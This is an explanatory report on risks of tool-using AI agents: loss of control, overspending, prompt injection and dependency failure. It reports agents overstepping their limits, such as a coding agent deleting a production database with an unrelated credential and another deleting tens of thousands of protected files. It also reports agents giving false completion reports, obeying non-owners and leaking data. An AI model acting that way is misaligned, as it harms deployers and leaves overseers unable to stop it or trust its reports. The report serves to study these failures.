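# Loss of control, cost escalation, security vulnerabilities and dependency failures in tool-using AI agents

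## How tool-using agents work and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops or someone stops it. It acts through tools, which are functions that read from or change something outside the model, such as a database query, a web browser or an email account. Suppose a company tells an agent to reconcile its ledger with the bank's statements and correct the mismatches. The agent can read and write the ledger database. It runs on an AI firm's model, which the company pays for by use, and relies on another company's tool to put dates and amounts into a standard format. Even this routine task can fail in four ways: the company can lose control of the agent, the agent can overspend, an outsider can manipulate it into harming the company, or something it relies on can break.

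### The loop

A run is one execution of the task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. It begins when the harness, which is ordinary software, assembles text for the model from the company's instruction, a description of each available tool, and perhaps some standing rules. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step. The model returns text that is either an answer for the user or a request, in a fixed format, to call a tool. The first request might be a query for all ledger entries dated in March.

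The harness, not the model, accesses the database. It reads the model's request, checks it against whatever permissions the company has set, runs the query and adds the result to the end of the context. It then sends the model the full context, which includes the instruction, the tool descriptions, the first request and its result. With the March entries now in its context, the model may request the bank's figures, then call the formatting tool on both sets, then write a correction. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an engineering newsletter's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes the same division of work. The model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when the loop is done. A bad outcome can therefore come from the model, which may make a bad request, or from the harness, which may allow it.

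AI firms measure and bill text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. The context grows with every step and goes back to the model every time, so late steps in a long run tend to cost more than early ones. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that every model has a context window, the most tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output, and that an agent could fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The harness then has to shorten or drop older material. In the ledger run, that might include the company's instruction to leave closed accounts alone.

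The formatting tool belongs to somebody else, and the harness usually connects to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools that others run. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the protocol to the summer of 2024. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source that November, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools in the standard format. Servers are attractive because a company can connect one without contacting its developers. However, text from a program the company did not write, and may be unable to inspect, then goes straight into the agent's context.

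To use the ledger, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, password or access token that lets its holder use a system. The database will run any permitted query that arrives with the right password, no matter who or what sent it.

Many deployers also put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. This protection is limited when the agent can still use outside systems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on isolated virtual machines and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. The agents also had email accounts, a chat server and permission to install software. The isolation protected the researchers' laptops but could not control what an agent might put in an email. Similarly, a sandboxed ledger agent with a live database password can still rewrite the ledger.

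### From text to action

A model without tools can be just as wrong as one with them, but a person has to carry out its suggestions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a model that lists steps while the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The post treats this as a nuisance, and it is one, but the user might also notice that the next correction would wipe out a customer's balance. Giving the model tools removes both the manual work and that check. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) make the same point about security in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*: text that is harmless in a chatbot can do a lot of harm in an agent with permission to write to a database.

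The company has, in effect, delegated authority to the agent. When the agent alters an entry, the change counts as the company's own until somebody reverses it. It is hard to determine how much authority firms are willing to delegate. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August survey of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In that survey, 56% of respondents either already let some changes reach their live systems with only automated checks and no human review, or were working towards that within a year. The July figure was 75%. The drop is probably due partly to differences in who responded, so the safer reading is that more than half of the August respondents accept the idea in some form.

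An agent's memory lets mistakes persist. Within a run, every earlier result stays in the context and influences the next step. Many agents also keep files between runs. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, stores an agent's notes, daily logs and operating instructions as files, feeds the instructions back to the model on every turn, and lets the agent edit all of these files. If the ledger agent wrongly notes in March that a supplier always bills in dollars, its April run may start from that note without anyone having looked at it.

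Other people also write some of the text in an agent's context. A ledger, for example, contains payment references, invoice notes and account names written by others, and these reach the model as text, just as the company's instruction does. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

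Agents work quickly, so one that misunderstands a bookkeeping rule can make hundreds of wrong entries before anyone reads the first, whereas a human bookkeeper would make perhaps a dozen in a morning. Some deployers respond by limiting how many steps an agent takes on its own. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% deployed their agents restrictively, typically with no more than ten steps before a human intervenes.

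The speed of agents would worry people less if agents reliably stopped and asked. Shapira and colleagues borrow a six-level scale of autonomy, from L0 to L5, on which an L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an L3 agent can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a human. They place their own agents at L2, since these could send email and run commands but could not reliably tell when a situation was beyond their competence. But the agents also rarely used the features that would have let them work unprompted, and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. These observations date from February 2026 and involved buggy software and the models of the time, so they are weak evidence about agents at the end of the year, but they do suggest that giving a model many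 permissions does not by default produce a runaway agent.

### Four risks, and how to tell a harm from its cause

*Loss of control* means that the people responsible for an agent cannot see, stop or undo its actions in time to prevent harm. For example, an agent that keeps a company's ledger might misread a rule and rewrite four thousand entries overnight. The company might then discover on Monday that its backup system has copied the new entries over the old ones.

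*Cost escalation* means that an agent spends more than its deployer would accept before anyone stops it. For example, an agent might keep calling a paid model all weekend about a single row that it cannot fix.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a *security vulnerability* as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or an accident can trigger. For example, an outsider types an instruction into a payment reference, and the agent, which has the database password, follows it and changes a supplier's bank details.

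A *dependency failure* is harm that starts when a model, tool, package, data source or partner the agent relies on breaks, changes or is compromised by an attacker. For example, if the company behind a formatting tool switches from day-month to month-day order, 3 April becomes 4 March throughout a set of accounts.

The four problems can overlap because the terms describe different kinds of things. Cost escalation is a type of damage, while dependency failure is a source of trouble. A security vulnerability is a weakness that can exist for years without harming anyone. Loss of control describes the situation of the people in charge. A single incident could involve all four, so there is little use in assigning it to only one.

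A more useful habit is to separate the harm, the trigger and the cause. Take the weekend of overspending. One row of the ledger has a blank where the amount should be. The formatting tool returns an error, the agent tries again with a slightly different request, gets another error, and carries on like that until Monday, because nobody set a limit on calls or on money. The harm is the money lost, the trigger is the blank, and the cause is the missing limit. (The example is invented, but not by much: a real accounting agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill, as Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reported.)

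The blank was also a cause, since without it the company would have kept its money. But ledgers contain many blanks, and if the company fills in only this one, the next odd value can start the same loop. A limit that actually stops the run caps the spending any odd value can cause, but it doesn't prevent every kind of harm. If the agent gave up on formatting after the first error and wrote a zero in the amount column, the run would cost a fraction of a cent and corrupt the accounts. The same blank would trigger this failure, but the cause would be that the agent could write to the ledger with nothing checking what it wrote.

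### What agents can do now

How far this applies outside an invented ledger depends on which tools agents actually have. The largest count so far, by Stein at the UK AI Security Institute, covers MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and had at least one star, then added the servers listed on Smithery, a public registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, and used a language model to filter out entries that were not servers, which left 19,388 servers with a total of 177,436 tools.

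The same language model then sorted the tools by what they do directly: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled a hundred tools. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, so the figures below are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

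| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most available tools only read data, but most downloads are now of tools that can act. These action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. The ledger agent's database tool is narrower, but if the agent also had a browser, it could reach the bank's website.

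The download figures count installations, not calls, and exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They also treat each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A popular browser server with one tool for reading pages and a dozen for clicking and typing therefore counts mostly as action, even for people who only use it to read pages. The 65% is closer to a measure of installed capability than of behaviour. There is also an error in the other direction, because the count leaves out all the tools that companies build for their own use.

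Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more high-stakes action tools than the general pattern would predict. The number of public servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents also increasingly help write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

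Use has grown a great deal since Stein's data end. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Those figures again count installations, but the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many actual MCP tool calls in August as in January. Growth inside companies is more uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), published in August, reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

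## Loss of control: what counts and what does not

Whether people have lost control of an agent depends on whether those responsible could see what it was doing, stop it in time, and undo what it had done. They don't need to be able to do all three. If someone notices at midnight that the ledger agent is writing wrong entries and halts the run, the company has kept control, even though a few entries need fixing. If nobody looks until Monday but a clean copy of the ledger survives from Friday, the company has probably kept control too, provided nobody paid a bill from the bad figures over the weekend. People have to notice a problem before they can stop the agent or undo its changes, except that a limit set in advance can stop a run when nobody is watching.

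Most of the difficulty lies in the words "in time". The deadline is when the harm happens. A bank may return a mistaken payment after three weeks, but that's little help to a supplier who needed the money on Friday. For a wrong ledger entry, the deadline might be the end of the month, and for a missing booking, it is when the customer arrives.

Loss of oversight is milder than loss of control. It means that the people responsible can't see or don't understand what the agent is doing. It often does no harm, but it becomes loss of control when the agent does damage that nobody can stop or reverse in time.

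### Degrees, and where other definitions draw the line

If the ledger agent posts an invoice to the wrong account, it has made an ordinary mistake, because it had permission to write there and the task required it to write something. It is more serious if the agent goes beyond its task, for instance by editing the supplier's own record so that the two figures agree. The company never asked for that and may not think to check for it. The worst case is an action that nobody can stop or reverse, such as sending money to a stranger who then disappears.

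This scale combines how far the agent strayed from its task with how little people can do about it. The two tend to rise together, because people prepare backups and limits for the actions they expect. But an agent can do permanent damage while staying within its task, or stray far from it and cause only problems that can be fixed in a minute. Under the three tests, going beyond the task is a warning sign, but only harm that people could not stop or undo in time counts as loss of control.

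Researchers have also defined loss of control in several other ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has three categories: "deviation" for harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent and maximally severe events such as human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains the same categories as combinations of severity and persistence. Deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is severe but does not persist, and strict loss of control is high on both. These categories leave out harm that is small but permanent, which a coding agent can easily cause.

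The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead distinguishes between passive and active loss of control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* summarises. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or feel pressure from competitors. In active loss of control, the systems get around or oppose human oversight. A company that stops checking its ledger agent after six good months is moving towards the passive kind. An agent that switched off its own activity log would be active loss of control, and the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face is closer to the active kind than the passive.

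*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* says that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This definition helps spot trouble early because it can apply before any harm occurs. It is also very broad. Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do next, so what counts as loss of control depends heavily on how much reliability one demands.

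*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives the strictest definition. An agent is out of control if it takes an action its operator has not authorised in the current state of the environment, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering an unauthorised action doesn't count, and neither does an attempt that the system blocks. Researchers can therefore determine whether an agent was out of control from records of what changed, without relying on the model's account of itself.

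The study applied this definition to 1,800 runs, varying the pressure on the agent to reach its goal, the strength of its limits, and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that agents caused outside effects only when weakened limits coincided with an opportunity. Pressure alone was not enough, and the effects disappeared once the researchers restored the limits. This is encouraging for anyone who can set limits on an agent but has little control over how the model responds to pressure.

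This definition and the three tests disagree mainly about authorisation. If the ledger agent corrupts four thousand entries it had permission to edit, *The Missing Boundary* might not count that as loss of control, even though the company is badly harmed. If the agent makes one forbidden edit and an accountant reverses it five minutes later, the strict definition counts it and the three tests don't. The strict definition is better for comparing models in a laboratory, but the three tests are more useful to a deployer, who mainly needs to know whether it can recover.

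### Error, misuse and misalignment

An error is a wrong action. Agents, like people, make errors constantly, and somebody usually corrects them. An error becomes a loss of control only when the people responsible can't prevent the harm that follows.

Misuse is harder to separate from loss of control, because the distinction depends on who is supposed to be in charge. If a bookkeeper tells the agent to hide a loss and it complies, the bookkeeper controls the agent, but the company's owners can have as little control over it as if it obeyed nobody.

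Misalignment means that a model pursues something its makers did not intend. Control depends on more than the model, including its permissions, the backups and who is watching. A misaligned model may be entirely under control if it runs in a sealed sandbox with an engineer ready to end the run. An agent pursuing the intended goal can still be out of control if it holds a powerful credential and misunderstands what the credential does.

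### Two deletions

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a commercial coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used a credential from a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that credential to manage web domains and didn't know it could also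 delete data.

The deleted volume held live data, and the backups appeared to have been deleted with it. The most recent copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

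Accounts differ on which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was a key to Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Railway, who were in a position to know and disagree on much else, both say it was a Railway token. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to choose.

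Nobody at PocketOS had a realistic chance to see or stop the deletion, which took nine seconds. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site and restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery did not undo the harm already done on Saturday, and PocketOS had still lost control of its agent.

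An access failure caused the damage, and a careless script with the same token would have done the same. Railway deleted data immediately when a program requested it, although its website gave human users 48 hours to change their minds. It has since extended that delay to programs. But somebody would have had to write the deletion into a script, whereas the agent arrived at it by itself, as a way of solving a different problem.

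When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This reply, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked. Still, both companies describe an attempt to fix a problem, and neither reports any sign of a hostile aim.

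The other deletion happened on a developer's own Windows computer in September 2026. The fullest report is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (the Russian title begins "I broke something"). The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a test copy of a project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live project. The agent's script followed them and deleted what it found there.

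The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's count, only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy and the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and that ten earlier repair jobs had gone smoothly. The agent reported the damage in a message telling the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished.

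The developer is the only source for all of this. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. If the account is accurate, far fewer people suffered than in the PocketOS case, but it is a clearer loss of control because the developer could not have stopped the script in time and could not recover the files.

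If the developer had kept an up-to-date copy on another machine, the incident would have been an inconvenience rather than a loss of control, even with the same agent, script and 103 seconds. Control is a relation between the agent and the people around it, so people can affect whether it is lost even when the agent behaves identically. *The Missing Boundary* offers a better measure of how a particular model tends to behave.

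| Case | Three tests | *The Missing Boundary* | *The Loss of Control Playbook* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's database | Lost control; data recovered too late to prevent the harm | Counts: a deletion nobody had authorised | Deviation or bounded, depending on how one weighs the customers' weekend |
| The 48,218 files | Lost control, permanently | Counts: the developer had protected the originals | No clear place: limited but permanent |
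| Ledger agent ruins entries it may edit, and no backup survives | Lost control | Doubtful: the agent had permission to edit | Depends on the damage; no clear place if it is small |
| Ledger agent attempts a forbidden payment and the bank blocks it | Kept control | Does not count | No harm to classify |

A single agent with permission to delete things can get out of control in seconds, so both deletions fit poorly with the idea that loss of control arrives slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects it to emerge gradually as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions, which may well be right for a whole society.

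### When the agent's report is wrong

The seeing test is harder to pass than it looks because people often learn what an agent did from its own written account. The best evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira and colleagues gave testers two weeks to break the six agents. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All had unrestricted command-line access. Each agent had an owner, but many of the people who wrote to the agents were not their owners.

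One tester, Natalie, told an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. She then wanted the email containing it gone. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered what it called a "nuclear" option: resetting its whole email set-up. Natalie approved. Ash checked again, and she approved again. The agent then wiped its local email client and announced that the secret was gone. But its owner, Chris, could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash had destroyed its own access to the mail and left the secret where it was. (The next day it wrote a public post about the affair, which did not help with the secrecy.)

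Chris was able to reinstall the mail software by hand, so the damage was modest. The false report is more worrying, because anyone who relied on it would have believed that a sensitive message no longer existed and would have had no reason to look for it. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in several cases: the agent said a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it was not. Reports could also be incomplete. When a tester asked an agent named Jarvis for all the emails from a twelve-hour period, it listed six, then eighteen after the tester asked it to cross-check.

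In several of the other cases, agents obeyed people who did not own them. Two agents carried out most of the requests they received from non-owners, including running commands and transferring files. Ash gave a tester records of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that tester. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. In each case, the owner had lost control of the agent to someone else. The agents still refused some requests, such as helping to forge an email's sender, and turned down some attempts at manipulation.

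The testers found at least ten significant security breaches, but the study doesn't show how common such failures are. Shapira and colleagues wanted to prove that each failure was possible, which takes only one example. They didn't count the occasions when nothing went wrong, and they encouraged people to cause trouble. The false reports are the finding most likely to carry over to ordinary use, because an agent can be wrong about whether it finished a task even when no one is attacking it.

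### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Oversight can also weaken when several well-behaved agents share a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no solution could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose how much to favour safety over cost.

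The teams favoured money, and their software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Most combinations of model and set-up had around 30 runs, so a single bad run does not explain the large gaps.

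Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when several parties could deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for testing, discovery and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the original gap.

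That figure is limited evidence because the adjustment shows only that the behaviours and the gap are correlated, not that one causes the other, and because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. The pattern was also less clear on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All five models were Anthropic's, so the numbers may not hold for other companies' agents.

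It was reasonable, in a way, for each coder to stick to its assigned part of the software, and PocketOS would have wanted the same from its agent. But when everyone on a team does this, someone also needs to be responsible for the whole system. The most reliable remedy in the study was to make one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

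None of these runs was a loss of control, because anyone could have tested the sepsis software before a hospital used it. The danger is that a deployer approves a model after watching one agent do a job well, then runs nine copies without checking again.

### Why approval weakens with volume

Making an agent ask before it acts is an obvious way to keep control, and it works well for a handful of requests. But suppose the ledger agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 would do serious harm. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on harmful requests being rare. If the accountant spent 15 seconds reading each request, the work would take 50 minutes a day and turn up one harmful request about every ten working days. An accountant who approved every request without reading it would make the right decision 99.95% of the time.

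Because bad requests are rare, reviewers get little reward for paying attention. An employer also can't tell from a very high acceptance rate whether anyone is reading the requests, since careful and careless reviewers would both accept nearly everything. The only way to tell them apart is to see how they handle a bad request, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

Even when people pay attention to approval requests, approval protects them only if the person asked can tell what the action will do and has the authority to approve it. A request to run a script that clears out an old test copy would have looked sensible to the developer who lost 48,218 files. To refuse it, the developer would have had to know that the copy contained links to the live project and that the script would follow them. Ash asked twice for confirmation before resetting its email, but it asked Natalie, who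 had no authority over the account.

A good counterargument is that many users have chosen autonomy and know what they are doing. Approving every step defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. Someone who has worked with one for months may have a good sense of where it goes wrong, and may do more good by watching for those moments and interrupting than by approving hundreds of harmless requests. Companies also relied on software that acts without asking long before agents arrived. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's customers had built automated systems that depended on it to carry out their commands immediately. Agents can also be too cautious, as those in *Agents of Chaos* often were.

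This reply is convincing for work that is slow or easy to reverse. If the ledger agent drafts corrections that take effect at the end of the day, an experienced accountant can let it run and check it occasionally. But a person needs enough time to step in, and neither Crane nor the developer had it. The agent also has to obey. Crane cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. People who want autonomy can safely have most of it if they still require approval for the few actions that are both fast and permanent. The accountant might then see two requests a week and would probably read them.

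## Cost escalation: why agents overspend

Approving steps one at a time is a poor safeguard against overspending because an agent seldom spends a large sum at once. Each step costs a few cents and a reviewer would be right to approve it, so the overspending is visible only in the total.

Whether that total counts as cost escalation depends on how much the deployer would accept, which is often unclear. A budget set in advance gives a clear threshold, but many people only discover their limit when they see the bill. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, checked his phone and found that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. His prepaid account automatically added $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. The case is roughly borderline, since Jenkins said a thousand was "not that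 much" but "pretty annoying" for one weekend.

### Large bills that are something else

Some very large bills are intentional. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's computing costs far more than its staff. Nvidia knows about this spending and keeps paying, so it isn't cost escalation, whether or not it is wise.

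Waste is spending that buys nothing useful, and it can happen well within budget. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* recounts that Amazon had an internal leaderboard ranking staff by how much AI they used, which encouraged waste because employees inflated their token counts to climb it. An agent that solves a valuable problem at ten times the agreed price has overspent but may not have wasted much.

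Theft of computing power can produce the same bill as an overspending agent. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon's cloud service, AWS, $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a single day using Claude models. A reporter on a podcast from The Register (2026) describes an Australian developer who had set a $250 spending cap with Google and woke up to a $10,000 bill. Google automatically raised the limits of established customers, in some cases to $100,000.

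No agent malfunctioned in either case. The cause was a credential in the wrong hands, although a limit that really stopped the spending would have helped both victims. (Denial of wallet, in which an attacker makes the victim's own system run up the bill, falls somewhere between theft and cost escalation.)

### Paying to read the same text again

Re-reading the growing context is the most basic reason agents are expensive. Suppose the first context has *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and step number *n* reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Adding these up gives the total for a run of *n* steps:

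*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The *nc* part is the original context, read *n* times. The rest comes from re-reading everything the agent has added since, and grows with the square of the number of steps. If the ledger agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, the added material accounts for half of all reading by step 11. Over 50 steps, the agent reads 2.95 million tokens. Over 200 steps, it reads 41.8 million, about fourteen times as many.

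AI firms reduce this cost with caching, which stores the results of processing a piece of text so that the model can read it again at a discount. According to The Next Web, cached text on Amazon's model service costs a tenth of the normal input price. The table below applies that discount to everything the model has read before. It assumes that caching always works and ignores any extra charge for storing the text.

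| Steps | Tokens read | Equivalent in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | 0.39 million |
| 100 | 10.9 million | 1.28 million |
| 200 | 41.8 million | 4.55 million |

Caching cuts the cost by almost 90%, but the cost still grows with the number of steps in nearly the same way. Going from 50 to 200 steps multiplies it by more than eleven. Growth slows once the context window is full and the harness starts dropping old material, because the model then reads about the same amount at each step, but by then each step is about as expensive as it can get.

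Text that an agent picks up early therefore adds more tokens to a run than the same text picked up late. In *TokenCast*, a study of how to forecast an agent's token use, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) express this as a product. If one stretch of a run adds *g* tokens to the context and *m* more calls follow, those calls read an extra *g* × *m* tokens. If the ledger agent opens a 20,000-token log file with 150 steps to go, the file adds 3 million tokens to the run, compared with 100,000 if only five steps remain.

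Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money*, measured the effect on real work. They gave eight models 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports with tests for checking the fixes, and ran each model on each problem four times. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Nearly all of the difference was input. (The paper calls the growth of input exponential, but if each step adds a similar amount, it is quadratic, as in the formula.)

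The share of the bill that comes from re-reading is less clear. In Bai and colleagues' cost breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached re-reading was the largest item in every phase of the work, even though each cached token is very cheap. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper*, found that the text Kimi K3 wrote made up only 2.7% of tokens but 51% of the cost. The split depends on each firm's prices and how often caching works, so a deployer has to check its own bills before deciding whether to trim the context, though cutting the number of steps saves money either way.

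### Retries, sub-agents and rented machines

A failed retry costs as much as a step that makes progress. When the ledger agent sends the same blank amount to the formatting tool for the fortieth time, the model first processes the previous 39 error messages again. Conventional software often fails more cheaply because, according to The Next Web, faulty code written by a person tends to crash, while a badly configured AI job keeps running and adding charges.

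Agents are also poor at recognising when to give up. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved 230 of the problems and all eight failed another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the problems nobody solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond them, so they keep exploring, retrying and re-reading. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at quitting, but the large difference between models suggests that deployers should test this themselves.

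Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, can make a job cheaper or much more expensive. Cost grows faster than the number of steps in a run, so splitting the 200-step run into four runs of 50 steps would reduce the tokens read from 41.8 million to 11.8 million. The agents would then use some of the saved tokens to brief each other and report back.

Costs can grow exponentially when sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. If every agent starts three more, four levels of sub-agents bring the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. At 50 steps each, they read about 357 million tokens, and each further level roughly triples that number. A limit of 50 steps per agent would not prevent this, because all 121 agents stay within it. The limit has to apply to all the agents combined.

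An agent with a cloud credential can also spend money without using many tokens. A request to rent a large server might take a few hundred tokens, costing well under a cent, while the server costs dollars an hour. Counting tokens won't reveal the server's cost. Charges also continue after the agent stops, until somebody finds the server and shuts it down.

### How much runs vary, and whether anyone can predict the bill

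A deployer can't reliably budget from one trial because the cost of the same task varies between runs. Published figures on how much it varies seem to conflict. Bai and colleagues report that two runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times, but also that the most expensive of four runs used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Smékal's study, published four months later in August 2026, reports a spread of just 1.34 times.

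These statistics measure different things but are mostly consistent. The figure of 30 is an extreme among 4,000 sets of four runs, one set for each of eight models on each of 500 problems. The factor of two is the average gap within a set. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run is from the median. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs fall between the median divided by 1.34 and the median multiplied by 1.34. Four runs from that distribution would typically span a factor of about 1.8, close to the two that Bai and colleagues found.

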